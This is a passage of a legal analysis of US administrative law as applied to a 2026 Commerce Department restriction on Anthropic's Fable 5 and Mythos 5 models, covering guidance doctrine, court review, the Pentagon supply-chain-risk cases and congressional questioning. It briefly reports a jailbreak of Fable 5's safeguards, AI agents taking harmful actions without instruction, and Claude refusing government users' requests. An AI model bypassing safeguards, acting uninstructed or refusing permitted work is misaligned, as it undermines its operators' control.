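Some later decisions are more favorable to agencies. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), mining companies and states said they had no real choice but to follow EPA guidance on pollution from coal mines in Appalachia. The court gave most weight to the guidance's actual legal effect and found that it had none, because the EPA would still have to justify any objection to a permit on other grounds. Under this approach, pressure to comply doesn't by itself turn guidance into a rule.

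Executive Order 14409's framework looks binding in practice but would be hard to challenge in court under either decision. In *Appalachian Power*, the EPA wrote the guidance and also had the power to object to permits. The three departments that designed the framework have no power over an AI launch. Commerce has the power to send a letter, but the order names it only as a department to consult. A challenger would have to show that Commerce punishes companies for not joining the framework. One letter, sent before the framework existed and on other stated grounds, is suggestive but weak evidence of that. The challenger would also need the framework's text, and the companies that have seen it have the least reason to sue.

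Winning might not help a challenger much either. A court would normally send the agencies back to take comments, and they could reply that a programme run partly by the NSA falls under the exemption for military functions. These cases apply even less to the request to OpenAI, which was a conversation about one product, with no general document for a court to set aside.

### Changing guidance and publishing it

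Agencies can also drop an interpretation as informally as they adopted it. The Labor Department said in 2006 that certain mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then said in 2010 that they were, without taking comments on the change. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this was lawful because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require notice and comment to issue an interpretive rule, and so doesn't require them to amend one.

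After *Perez*, cloud companies that relied on BIS's three advisory opinions had little procedural protection. The Supreme Court said that an agency needs better reasons to reverse its view when people have relied seriously on it. But courts enforce that duty through the Act's provisions on judicial review, and Congress also exempted export controls from those. BIS could therefore immediately abandon the reading of the law on which Anthropic had built a worldwide business, and it owed less explanation for doing so than the Labor Department had owed mortgage lenders in *Perez*.

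The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that studies how other agencies work, has made recommendations on these problems, which agencies are free to ignore. In 2017 it advised agencies not to use policy statements to bind the public, to state prominently that the statements are not binding, and to give people a fair chance to argue for a different approach. It also said that an agency that makes an exception for one company should explain why, so that others in the same position can ask for it too. In 2019 the Conference extended much of this advice to interpretive rules, and separately urged agencies to put their guidance online where people can find it.

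The Freedom of Information Act does require agencies to publish their statements of general policy, or at least make them available to the public, unless an exemption applies. The exemption for classified information would protect the benchmark and its threshold, but it would be hard to apply to the framework if the text is unclassified, as the official's remark to Axios implies. The government might respond that the framework only sets terms for a voluntary arrangement, or that parts of it reveal companies' confidential information. Neither seems a strong reason to withhold the whole document.

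Trump set stricter limits on agency guidance in his first term. Executive Order 13891, which he signed in October 2019, required agencies to list their guidance in a searchable online database and generally to take comments on significant documents. Executive Order 13892, signed the same day, told agencies to penalise companies only under standards they had stated publicly. President Biden revoked both orders in January 2021. Trump revoked Biden's revocation in January 2025, but that did not by itself revive the 2019 orders, and he doesn't seem to have reissued them.

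Two general policies that cover agency guidance appear to remain in force. A 2007 bulletin from the White House budget office sets standards for significant guidance but exempts most documents on military and foreign affairs functions. Executive Order 14192, from January 2025, requires agencies to offset new regulations, including guidance, by repealing existing ones, but it exempts national security. Neither would require the administration to publish the framework.

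Governments can also address this subject publicly. On 16 October NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take harmful actions without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice on preparing for, detecting and reporting such incidents. Any developer can read the guidance, including those that officials have never invited to a briefing.

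### Parrillo's interviews

Courts ask whether an agency made its guidance binding. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied why companies obey guidance that they could legally ignore, and published the results in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). For the study, which the Administrative Conference commissioned, he interviewed 135 people, including agency officials, lawyers and managers from regulated industries, and people from advocacy groups. They worked in areas such as drugs, the environment and banking. The interviews were unstructured, and Parrillo found many of his subjects through other people's recommendations.

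His interviewees described four main pressures. Companies that need an agency's approval before they can sell something follow its guidance because disputing it could delay approval by months. Companies that deal with the same officials year after year, as banks do with their examiners, want to keep their goodwill. Many companies also employ compliance staff, whose professional standing depends on taking the agency's views seriously and who argue for those views inside the firm. Finally, companies fear enforcement, and may comply even when they expect to win in court, because proceedings are slow and expensive and a loss could be severe.

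Parrillo found less bad faith among officials than critics of guidance tend to assume. An official who makes an exception for one company has to spend time on its case and may face complaints of favouritism from its competitors. More companies will then ask for the same treatment. Refusing everyone is easier and looks fairer, so guidance becomes binding in practice even when nobody set out to evade notice and comment. Many companies prefer this because they want to know what will satisfy the agency.

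The study explains how these pressures work but can't measure how common they are. Parrillo did not draw a random sample, and people who agree to talk about guidance may remember the cases that annoyed them most. He also studied mostly established programmes, in which an agency has a clear legal power and companies can read its guidance. Frontier AI has neither feature, so some of the causes he identified apply to it better than others.

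### How far his causes fit AI developers

OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, whereas a drug company commits an offence if it sells a new drug without approval. Yet OpenAI waited, and Lutnick spoke as though approval were necessary. Delay hurts AI developers because a model may lead its rivals for only a few months. The Next Web points out that each week in the preview gave competitors time to court OpenAI's business customers. To avoid delay, a developer might cooperate if that brings quick clearance, or launch without asking if the government seems slow or unlikely to act.

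Continuing relationships probably matter more. The largest developers meet federal testers before most major launches, and several also sell to the government or want contracts with it. However, while a bank knows its examiners, an AI company has to satisfy Commerce, the NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices. Axios reports that a mix of officials will run the reviews instead of a single agency. Goodwill with one of them may not help much with another. Anthropic, for example, had long cooperated with government testers but still ended up in a court fight with the Pentagon.

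Compliance staff are the hardest of the four to assess. Frontier developers employ safety researchers who often want outside testing for their own reasons and may well argue for taking part. But compliance officers need a written text to work from, and even at a company that has seen the framework, they would have to advise on undefined terms such as "state-of-the-art". If a review also keeps engineers away from their own model, some people inside the company will push against taking part.

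Since the June letter, fear of enforcement explains well why AI developers comply, perhaps better than in most of the fields Parrillo studied. The companies he describes worried about long proceedings that they might eventually win, whereas an "is informed" letter needs no proceeding. The fit is poor, however, in what companies get for complying. The main thing a company usually gets for following ordinary guidance is the expectation that the agency will leave it alone. If officials did approve Fable 5 before its launch, as Anthropic says, a successful review protects a developer only until someone finds the next jailbreak. Developers may still take part because staying out looks riskier, but they have less reason to accept expensive conditions.

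All four pressures are weaker for companies outside the largest few. A small drug maker can read the same guidance as its biggest competitor and follow it without meeting an official. Semafor noted that AI companies that officials had not briefed could face a complicated choice about opting in, since they would be agreeing to terms they had not seen. Many of these companies have less advanced models that the framework probably doesn't cover. But if one of them trains a much better model, it has to find out from officials it has never dealt with whether it should have asked for a review.

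## Enforcement discretion and review by the courts

A developer that stays out of the voluntary framework has to guess whether officials will act against it. US law gives officials wide freedom to decide, known as enforcement discretion. Courts seldom review an agency's decision to leave a company alone. They are more willing to review a decision to act, but Congress has exempted export controls from the usual process for that review.

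### Decisions not to act

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop those states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, because the FDA had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

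The Court reasoned that an agency must weigh whether someone broke the law, whether the agency would win and whether the case deserves its limited staff, and that an agency can do this better than a judge. It added that an agency that declines to enforce uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, and it compared that decision to a prosecutor's choice not to charge a suspect.

Congress can override the presumption by telling the agency when it must enforce the law. The Court did not decide whether the presumption applies when an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly believes it has no power to do so, when the refusal violates the Constitution, or when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties under the statute.

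That last possibility is one reason courts distinguish a general policy of non-enforcement from a single decision not to enforce. In *Crowley Caribbean Transport v. Peña* (1994), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that a single decision usually mixes law with the facts of one case, which makes it hard to review. In a general policy, an agency is more likely to be stating what it thinks the law means, which judges can check.

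Commerce's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a policy of this general kind, but a challenger would have needed standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, because a party normally has no legal interest in whether the government enforces the law against someone else. Companies that no longer needed a licence had no injury to claim, and a citizen who thought model weights too dangerous to export would probably have lacked standing as well.

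For the same reason, Anthropic could not have sued to make Commerce send OpenAI a letter too. It could only have challenged the letter it received. *Chaney* helps with that challenge, because the Court noted that an agency that acts uses coercive power and gives judges something definite to review. Lutnick imposed a new requirement on one company. Strictly speaking, this was not enforcement, since he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, and it is even further than enforcement from the inaction that *Chaney* protects.

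### Claims of unequal treatment and lack of notice

Under the APA, a court can set aside an agency's decision if the agency treats similar companies differently without a reason. ECRA exempts export controls from that part of the APA, so a company that receives a letter has to rely on the Constitution, which requires much less justification from the agency.

*Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) allows a single person to bring a "class of one" claim by showing that officials intentionally treated them differently from others in the same position and had no rational basis for it. The village had refused to connect a house to the water supply unless the owner gave it a 33-foot easement, though it had asked other owners for 15 feet. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court warned that such claims are poorly suited to decisions that call for individual judgment.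 For example, a traffic officer who stops one speeding driver out of many does not violate that driver's rights, unless the officer chose the driver on a forbidden ground such as race.

Agencies may also enforce the law against one firm in an industry at a time. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Moog Industries, a maker of car parts, to stop a discriminatory pricing practice. Moog wanted the order postponed until the commission acted against competitors that were allegedly doing the same thing. In *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the commission could decide whether to postpone the order, unless it patently abused its discretion.

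Anthropic would probably lose a claim of unequal treatment in court, though the complaint is much stronger as a criticism of policy. Its best evidence is its own finding that GPT-5.5 could do the tasks in Amazon's report. But Commerce could answer that Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, that someone had just got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that nobody had reported the same about GPT-5.5. A judge applying the rational-basis test could accept those distinctions without finding them convincing. OpenAI also agreed two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6, which gives Commerce an innocent explanation for never sending OpenAI a letter.

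A fair-notice claim fits the letter even less well. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Federal Communications Commission found that Fox and ABC had broken its indecency rules by broadcasting isolated swear words and a few seconds of nudity. When the programmes aired, the commission had not yet announced that such brief moments could break the rules. The Supreme Court set the findings aside because the broadcasters could not have known what the law required.

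Lutnick restricted what Anthropic could do from that evening onwards but did not penalise it for serving foreign customers over the previous three days. If he had penalised it, *Fox* would have been a strong defence, given what BIS had told cloud companies for years. *Fox* might also help Anthropic if Commerce accused it of breaking the June settlement, whose detailed terms are not public. The principle applies more directly to chip suppliers, because BIS now reads its October 2023 rule differently. A supplier facing a fine for a shipment in 2024 could make much the same argument as Fox did.

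### The supply-chain-risk cases

The third way to claim selective treatment is to allege retaliation, and Anthropic has already litigated such a claim against the Pentagon. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

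The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these as well. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

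The Pentagon then designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, relying largely on what officials had written. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page risk assessment, counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. Two days after finishing the assessment, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

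Lin also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change Claude's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake if the Pentagon had shown it the assessment first.

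On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the two statutes define the risk differently. The statute before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The one before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that it did not matter whether Anthropic meant any harm.

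According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress was worried about foreign sabotage. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

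The different definitions can explain why the two courts disagreed about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about retaliation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued in March that punishing someone for refusing to take part in an activity is not automatically punishing speech, but added that Trump and Hegseth had almost admitted they were annoyed partly by what Anthropic expressed.

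The two courts also judged measures of different breadth. The D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from Pentagon systems and contracts, and a refusal to accept contract terms might well explain that. Lin also had to consider Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing even unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. Measures that go so far beyond the contract make it easier to infer that the government wanted to punish Anthropic.

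Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). No decision had been reported by then, so the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. A permanent injunction blocks the measures that Lin reviewed, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports no known further action in that case.

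### Whether the June letter was retaliation

Lin's findings make it reasonable to suspect the June letter, since they show that senior officials had been willing to punish Anthropic for its public statements a few months earlier. The Pentagon also reaffirmed its designation on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick wrote, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

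But Hegseth's motives in February are weak evidence of Lutnick's in June. Commerce was a defendant in the California case, and Lin's First Amendment ruling covers it, but only because its offices had removed Claude from their computers on the president's orders. Lutnick was not part of the contract dispute, and he is not known to have written anything about Anthropic like the posts Lin relied on. The timing also suggests another cause, since the letter came a day after Amazon's finding reached the Treasury Secretary.

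The government's interest in Mythos both hurts and helps its case. Lin treated the White House's talks with Anthropic in April about using the model as a sign that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. The talks also suggest that some officials wanted to work with Anthropic by then, which makes spite a less likely motive for a letter in June.

On the public evidence, Anthropic would probably not win a retaliation claim over the June letter. Even if it could show that resentment played some part, Commerce would reply that it would have sent the letter anyway because of the jailbreak. The Pentagon had no such event to cite. Internal messages could change this assessment, as they did in California, but nobody has obtained Commerce's.

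### Routes to court for a company that gets a letter

A company that challenges a federal agency normally sues under the APA. Judges can then require the agency to produce its record, check whether it considered the important facts, and reject a decision it cannot reasonably explain. Lin used several of these powers against the Pentagon when she found that it had skipped required steps and given reasons that looked like pretexts. ECRA's exemption would have prevented Anthropic from asking a judge to use them against Commerce.

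Under ECRA, a company can still sue on the ground that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit accepted that ECRA did not bar such claims but found that this one was unlikely to succeed.

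Ultra vires claims rarely succeed. The challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake about what the statute means isn't enough. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Anthropic lost one even in California, where it won nearly everything else, because Lin found that it had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

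The strongest general objection to the June letter is that using a model remotely is not an export. Under this standard, however, Commerce can defend its contrary view as at least a possible reading of the statute, which doesn't mention remote access. The exception for "informational materials" in section 4817(b)(4) is more promising because it looks like the specific prohibition an ultra vires claim needs, provided a court agrees that it covers a language model.

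Constitutional claims also remain available. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man whom the CIA had dismissed because he was gay could not challenge his dismissal under the APA but could bring constitutional claims. The Court required a very clear statement from Congress before it would read a statute as barring courts from hearing such claims, and ECRA contains none.

### The right to see unclassified evidence

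Anthropic's most useful constitutional claim might have been about procedure. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, some near airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Obama then told it to sell the projects. Neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls the evidence.

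In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The court said Ralls should have received notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but it did not require the government to disclose classified material. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the court held that it could still consider whether the procedure had been fair.

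The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning on 18 August 2026 in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had publicly labelled a "Chinese military company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the ruling as requiring the government to notify a company and let it answer the unclassified evidence before attaching such a label, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. A general appeal to national security is not enough. But the D.C. Circuit left Hesai's label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

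Anthropic could argue that it received even less information than Ralls did. Officials described the jailbreak by phone, and Lutnick's letter cited no evidence. Officials might have been unable to disclose intelligence about Chinese users, but that can't explain why they withheld Amazon's report, which a private company wrote about Anthropic's own product.

Commerce would have two good answers. First, Ralls lost land and contracts it had already bought, whereas Anthropic kept its models and could lawfully go on serving Americans, at least on paper. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Second, courts accept a hearing after the government acts when delay would defeat the purpose, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before it can be frozen. If officials really believed that a foreign service could use the jailbreak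 that weekend, they had a reason to act first.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling helps Commerce less on this point than it seems to. The majority rejected Anthropic's due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and given it a chance to contest them, MeriTalk reports. Lutnick did neither in the June letter, and the regulation he used has no appeal procedure. The talks that began the following Monday gave Anthropic an informal hearing, which a court might accept as enough. But the urgency that Friday night doesn't explain why a company should still have no written statement of the evidence a week later.

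A successful claim of this kind might achieve little, because the court would probably tell Commerce to disclose its unclassified evidence and reconsider, and Commerce could then impose the same requirement again. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the September majority thought that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. In June, though, Anthropic had something specific to tell officials, because it could show them other models performing the same tasks.

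### When an order is final enough to challenge

Agencies often argue that a company has sued too early. Mike and Chantell Sackett were building a house in Idaho when the Environmental Protection Agency told them that their land contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore it. The agency refused them a hearing and argued that they could not sue until it took them to court, while possible penalties of up to $75,000 a day built up. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously let them challenge the order right away.

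*U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016) extended this to a formal finding that did not order anyone to do anything. The Corps had determined that a Minnesota peat company's land contained waters covered by federal law. The company could have mined without a permit and risked prosecution, or spent heavily on an application first. The Court held that it did not have to do either before suing, and that the finding was final even though the Corps could revise it later.

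Lutnick's letter easily meets this standard. It bound Anthropic immediately, carried criminal and civil penalties, and left nothing more for Commerce to decide. The phrase "until further notice" would not have made it tentative, and Commerce could hardly insist that Anthropic apply for a licence first, particularly under a presumption of denial. Lin was willing to treat even Hegseth's post on X as a final action, because in it Hegseth told contractors, without qualification, what they could not do. OpenAI would have had more trouble challenging the request to limit GPT-5.6, because the request had no direct legal consequences.

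*Sackett* and *Hawkes* interpret the APA, however, and neither creates a right to sue where Congress has made the APA inapplicable. They would help a judge reject the argument that Anthropic had sued too soon, but Anthropic would still have needed an ultra vires or constitutional claim.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that they lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June and could not do their jobs. Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that AI advances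 so fast that a company cannot regain the ground it loses during a suspension.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the requirement and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to suspend the requirement during the case. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion also argued in its complaint that Fable and its outputs were informational materials.

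ECRA's exclusion would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim. Legion's position as a customer would have been another, because the government could have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off Legion's American staff, since Lutnick had restricted only foreign nationals. That argument is weaker for the Canadian developers, whom the letter covered directly.

No court heard these arguments. The government had not responded when The Next Web reported on the suit on 24 June, and no later answer on the merits is publicly known. The ordinary federal rules gave it 60 days to respond. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by 7 July. Courts still have not decided whether a foreigner's use of an AI model over the internet is an export.

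### Why courts seldom get to decide

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If a court can no longer grant any remedy, the case is moot and the court must dismiss it. Commerce can therefore avoid an unfavorable judgment by withdrawing a letter. It may not have withdrawn the June letter for that reason, and the settlement terms suggest that it had other reasons.

A government cannot always end a lawsuit by withdrawing the action being challenged. To have the case dismissed as moot, a defendant that voluntarily stops its conduct must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List while his case was pending and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case was not moot, because he might do the same things again and be put back on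 the list.

Legion could have relied on *Fikre* to argue that its case should continue. Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the requirement, a more open threat than the one in *Fikre*, so a judge might well have agreed. But Legion had its model back, and it would have been paying lawyers to settle a question that mattered mainly to other companies.

An 18-day restriction also ends before most courts can rule on it. Even in Anthropic's California case against the Pentagon, which moved very quickly, Lin took 17 days to issue a preliminary injunction and more than five months to reach a final decision. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks just to refuse an emergency request to suspend the other designation. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter on the first Monday, it might have won a temporary order a day or two before Commerce lifted the requirement, if at all. Anthropic could not then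 have continued the case by seeking its lost revenue, because the government is generally immune from claims for money over this kind of regulatory decision.

Anthropic also had reasons not to antagonise Commerce. When reporters asked about Legion's lawsuit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". Anthropic was willing to litigate and was suing the Pentagon at the time, but its position in that dispute was different. The Pentagon had announced a permanent exclusion after negotiations failed, and Anthropic expected the exclusion to cost it billions of dollars. In June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the officials who could restore its best product within days and could restrict its next one with another letter.

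The chip companies that received "is informed" letters faced a similar choice. Nvidia, Cadence and Synopsys are not known to have challenged their letters in court, and all three need licences from BIS for other sales. A customer like Legion depends less on Commerce's goodwill, but it usually has less money and a less direct legal claim.

### Deference on national security

Even if a company gets a hearing, judges will be reluctant to second-guess officials about a security threat. Officials see intelligence that judges normally don't, and they can act on a pattern of small clues that would not prove anything in a trial. The Constitution gives the president and Congress most of the responsibility for defence and foreign relations, and voters can hold them accountable for failures. Judges also worry that if they lift a restriction and an attack follows, nobody can reverse the damage.

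The D.C. Circuit weighed those harms when it refused Anthropic's emergency request in April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges' comparison between "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. That comparison was fair for a decision about what the military buys, but the June letter harmed a much larger group, including hospitals, banks and software firms that might have used the models to find flaws in their own systems. A court weighing the public interest in the June letter would have had security arguments on both sides.

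Judicial deference has limits even where the government's interest is strong. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the government's judgment that seemingly harmless help, such as legal training, could assist terrorist groups, but it also wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Lin quoted that passage and asked whether officials had behaved as though they believed their own explanation. A judge can assess that without expertise in weapons or software, and Lin did not claim to know better than the Pentagon how dangerous a compromised model would be.

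A court reviewing the June letter would probably have accepted that Fable 5 could help a foreign intelligence service, and might have accepted that the jailbreak made this more likely. It would have had less reason to defer to Commerce on whether Congress allowed the department to restrict remote use. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges in ordinary cases decide for themselves what a statute means. But *Loper Bright* also rests on the part of the APA from which Congress exempted export controls, so a judge might have upheld Lutnick's reading without thinking it was the best one.

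## Criticism from Congress and the administration's answers

Because no court ruled on the June letter, officials have had to defend it mainly to Congress. Most of the members who complained accepted that the government may sometimes need to stop a model, but they objected that Lutnick had acted privately, against one company, under a standard nobody else could read.

### The House letter of 18 June

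Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick six days after he restricted the models. The Democrats were Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, and Ted Lieu, who leads a Democratic commission on AI (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). The Republicans were Jay Obernolte, a video game developer and one of his party's leading voices on AI, and Scott Franklin, who had joined a bipartisan House task force on AI in 2024.

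The members asked 12 questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They also offered a classified meeting, so the secrecy of some evidence was not a good reason for Commerce to stay silent. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, though officials may have briefed the members privately. Lutnick, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler and other officials have answered some of the questions elsewhere.

| What the members asked | What officials have said in public |
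|---|---|
| Which laws does the department rely on? | Lutnick's letter cites section 744.22(b) and section 4817(b)(1). Officials have not said whether they also rely on the general power to send letters. |
| Did it follow the legal process for identifying an emerging technology? | Kessler said other agencies did not have to review the letter. He is not known to have addressed the comment period. |
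| What facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use? | Officials have named the risk but published no evidence for it. |
| Who evaluated the models? | Kessler pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. |
| Do other models, including open-weight ones, have the same capability? | No public answer. |
| Did Anthropic have a chance to fix the problem first? | Sacks and unnamed officials say it did and that it refused. Anthropic denies refusing. |
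| What would get the restriction lifted? | Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments when he lifted it, but published no criteria beforehand. |
| Will other developers get such letters, or will there be a general rule? | Kessler expects public rules for the whole industry. |

The unanswered question about other models is probably the most important. The members asked what "principled distinctions" the department was drawing so that other developers could tell whether they might face similar action. Commerce could have said whether it had tested any competing models without revealing how the jailbreak worked. If it had tested none, it had no basis for thinking that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, though it might still have thought the model dangerous enough to justify acting.

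In their last question, the members asked whether Commerce would use notice and comment if it extended the control to everyone. The Office of Rep. Liccardo presents notice and comment as a legal requirement under section 4817. That is a fair reading of the section, but a general rule under Commerce's other powers would have needed no comment period. Such a rule would have addressed the complaint about unequal treatment but not the one about public comment.

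### Kessler's testimony on 14 July

Kessler faced questions in person at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his agency's budget. The committee's title for the hearing included "the AI arms race," but his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), did not mention the June letter or AI models. He mostly asked for money to enforce existing controls. The president's budget would raise the enforcement unit's spending from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669.

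In his opening statement, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up the letter and said officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler replied that BIS does not "necessarily" put "is informed" letters through the interagency process it uses for licences, according to S&P Global. He was right that the regulation Lutnick used does not require that review. But Meeks was asking whether this was a good way to make policy, and a review might have been wise even though it was not legally required.

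Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny this. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

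If that is right, the centre's assessment is the most important document missing from the public record. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before the company changed them. Kessler and Anthropic could both be telling the truth, because strong safeguards can fail against one technique, and the researchers may have judged the safeguards while other officials judged the risk from foreign users. Lutnick sent the letter about a day after Jassy took Amazon's finding to the Treasury Secretary. That left officials little time to evaluate the finding, unless Commerce had heard about it sooner or Kessler was referring to earlier tests.

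Kessler's explanation also differs from that of an unnamed official, who told Fox Business in June that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw had damaged the government's trust and led to the controls. A developer that wants to avoid a letter needs to know which account is correct, because it can change how it responds to officials but not how attractive a capable model is to foreign spies.

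Ami Bera, a California Democrat, had nearly the opposite concern from Meeks. He praised Anthropic for cooperating and asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that his agency had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that developers now knew about them. According to S&P Global's paraphrase, he was talking about companies that do not follow the pathway in Executive Order 14409. If so, his reply is the clearest public evidence so far that a developer might face export controls for declining a voluntary review. He may have meant only that BIS would act if an untested model proved dangerous, which is much easier to defend.

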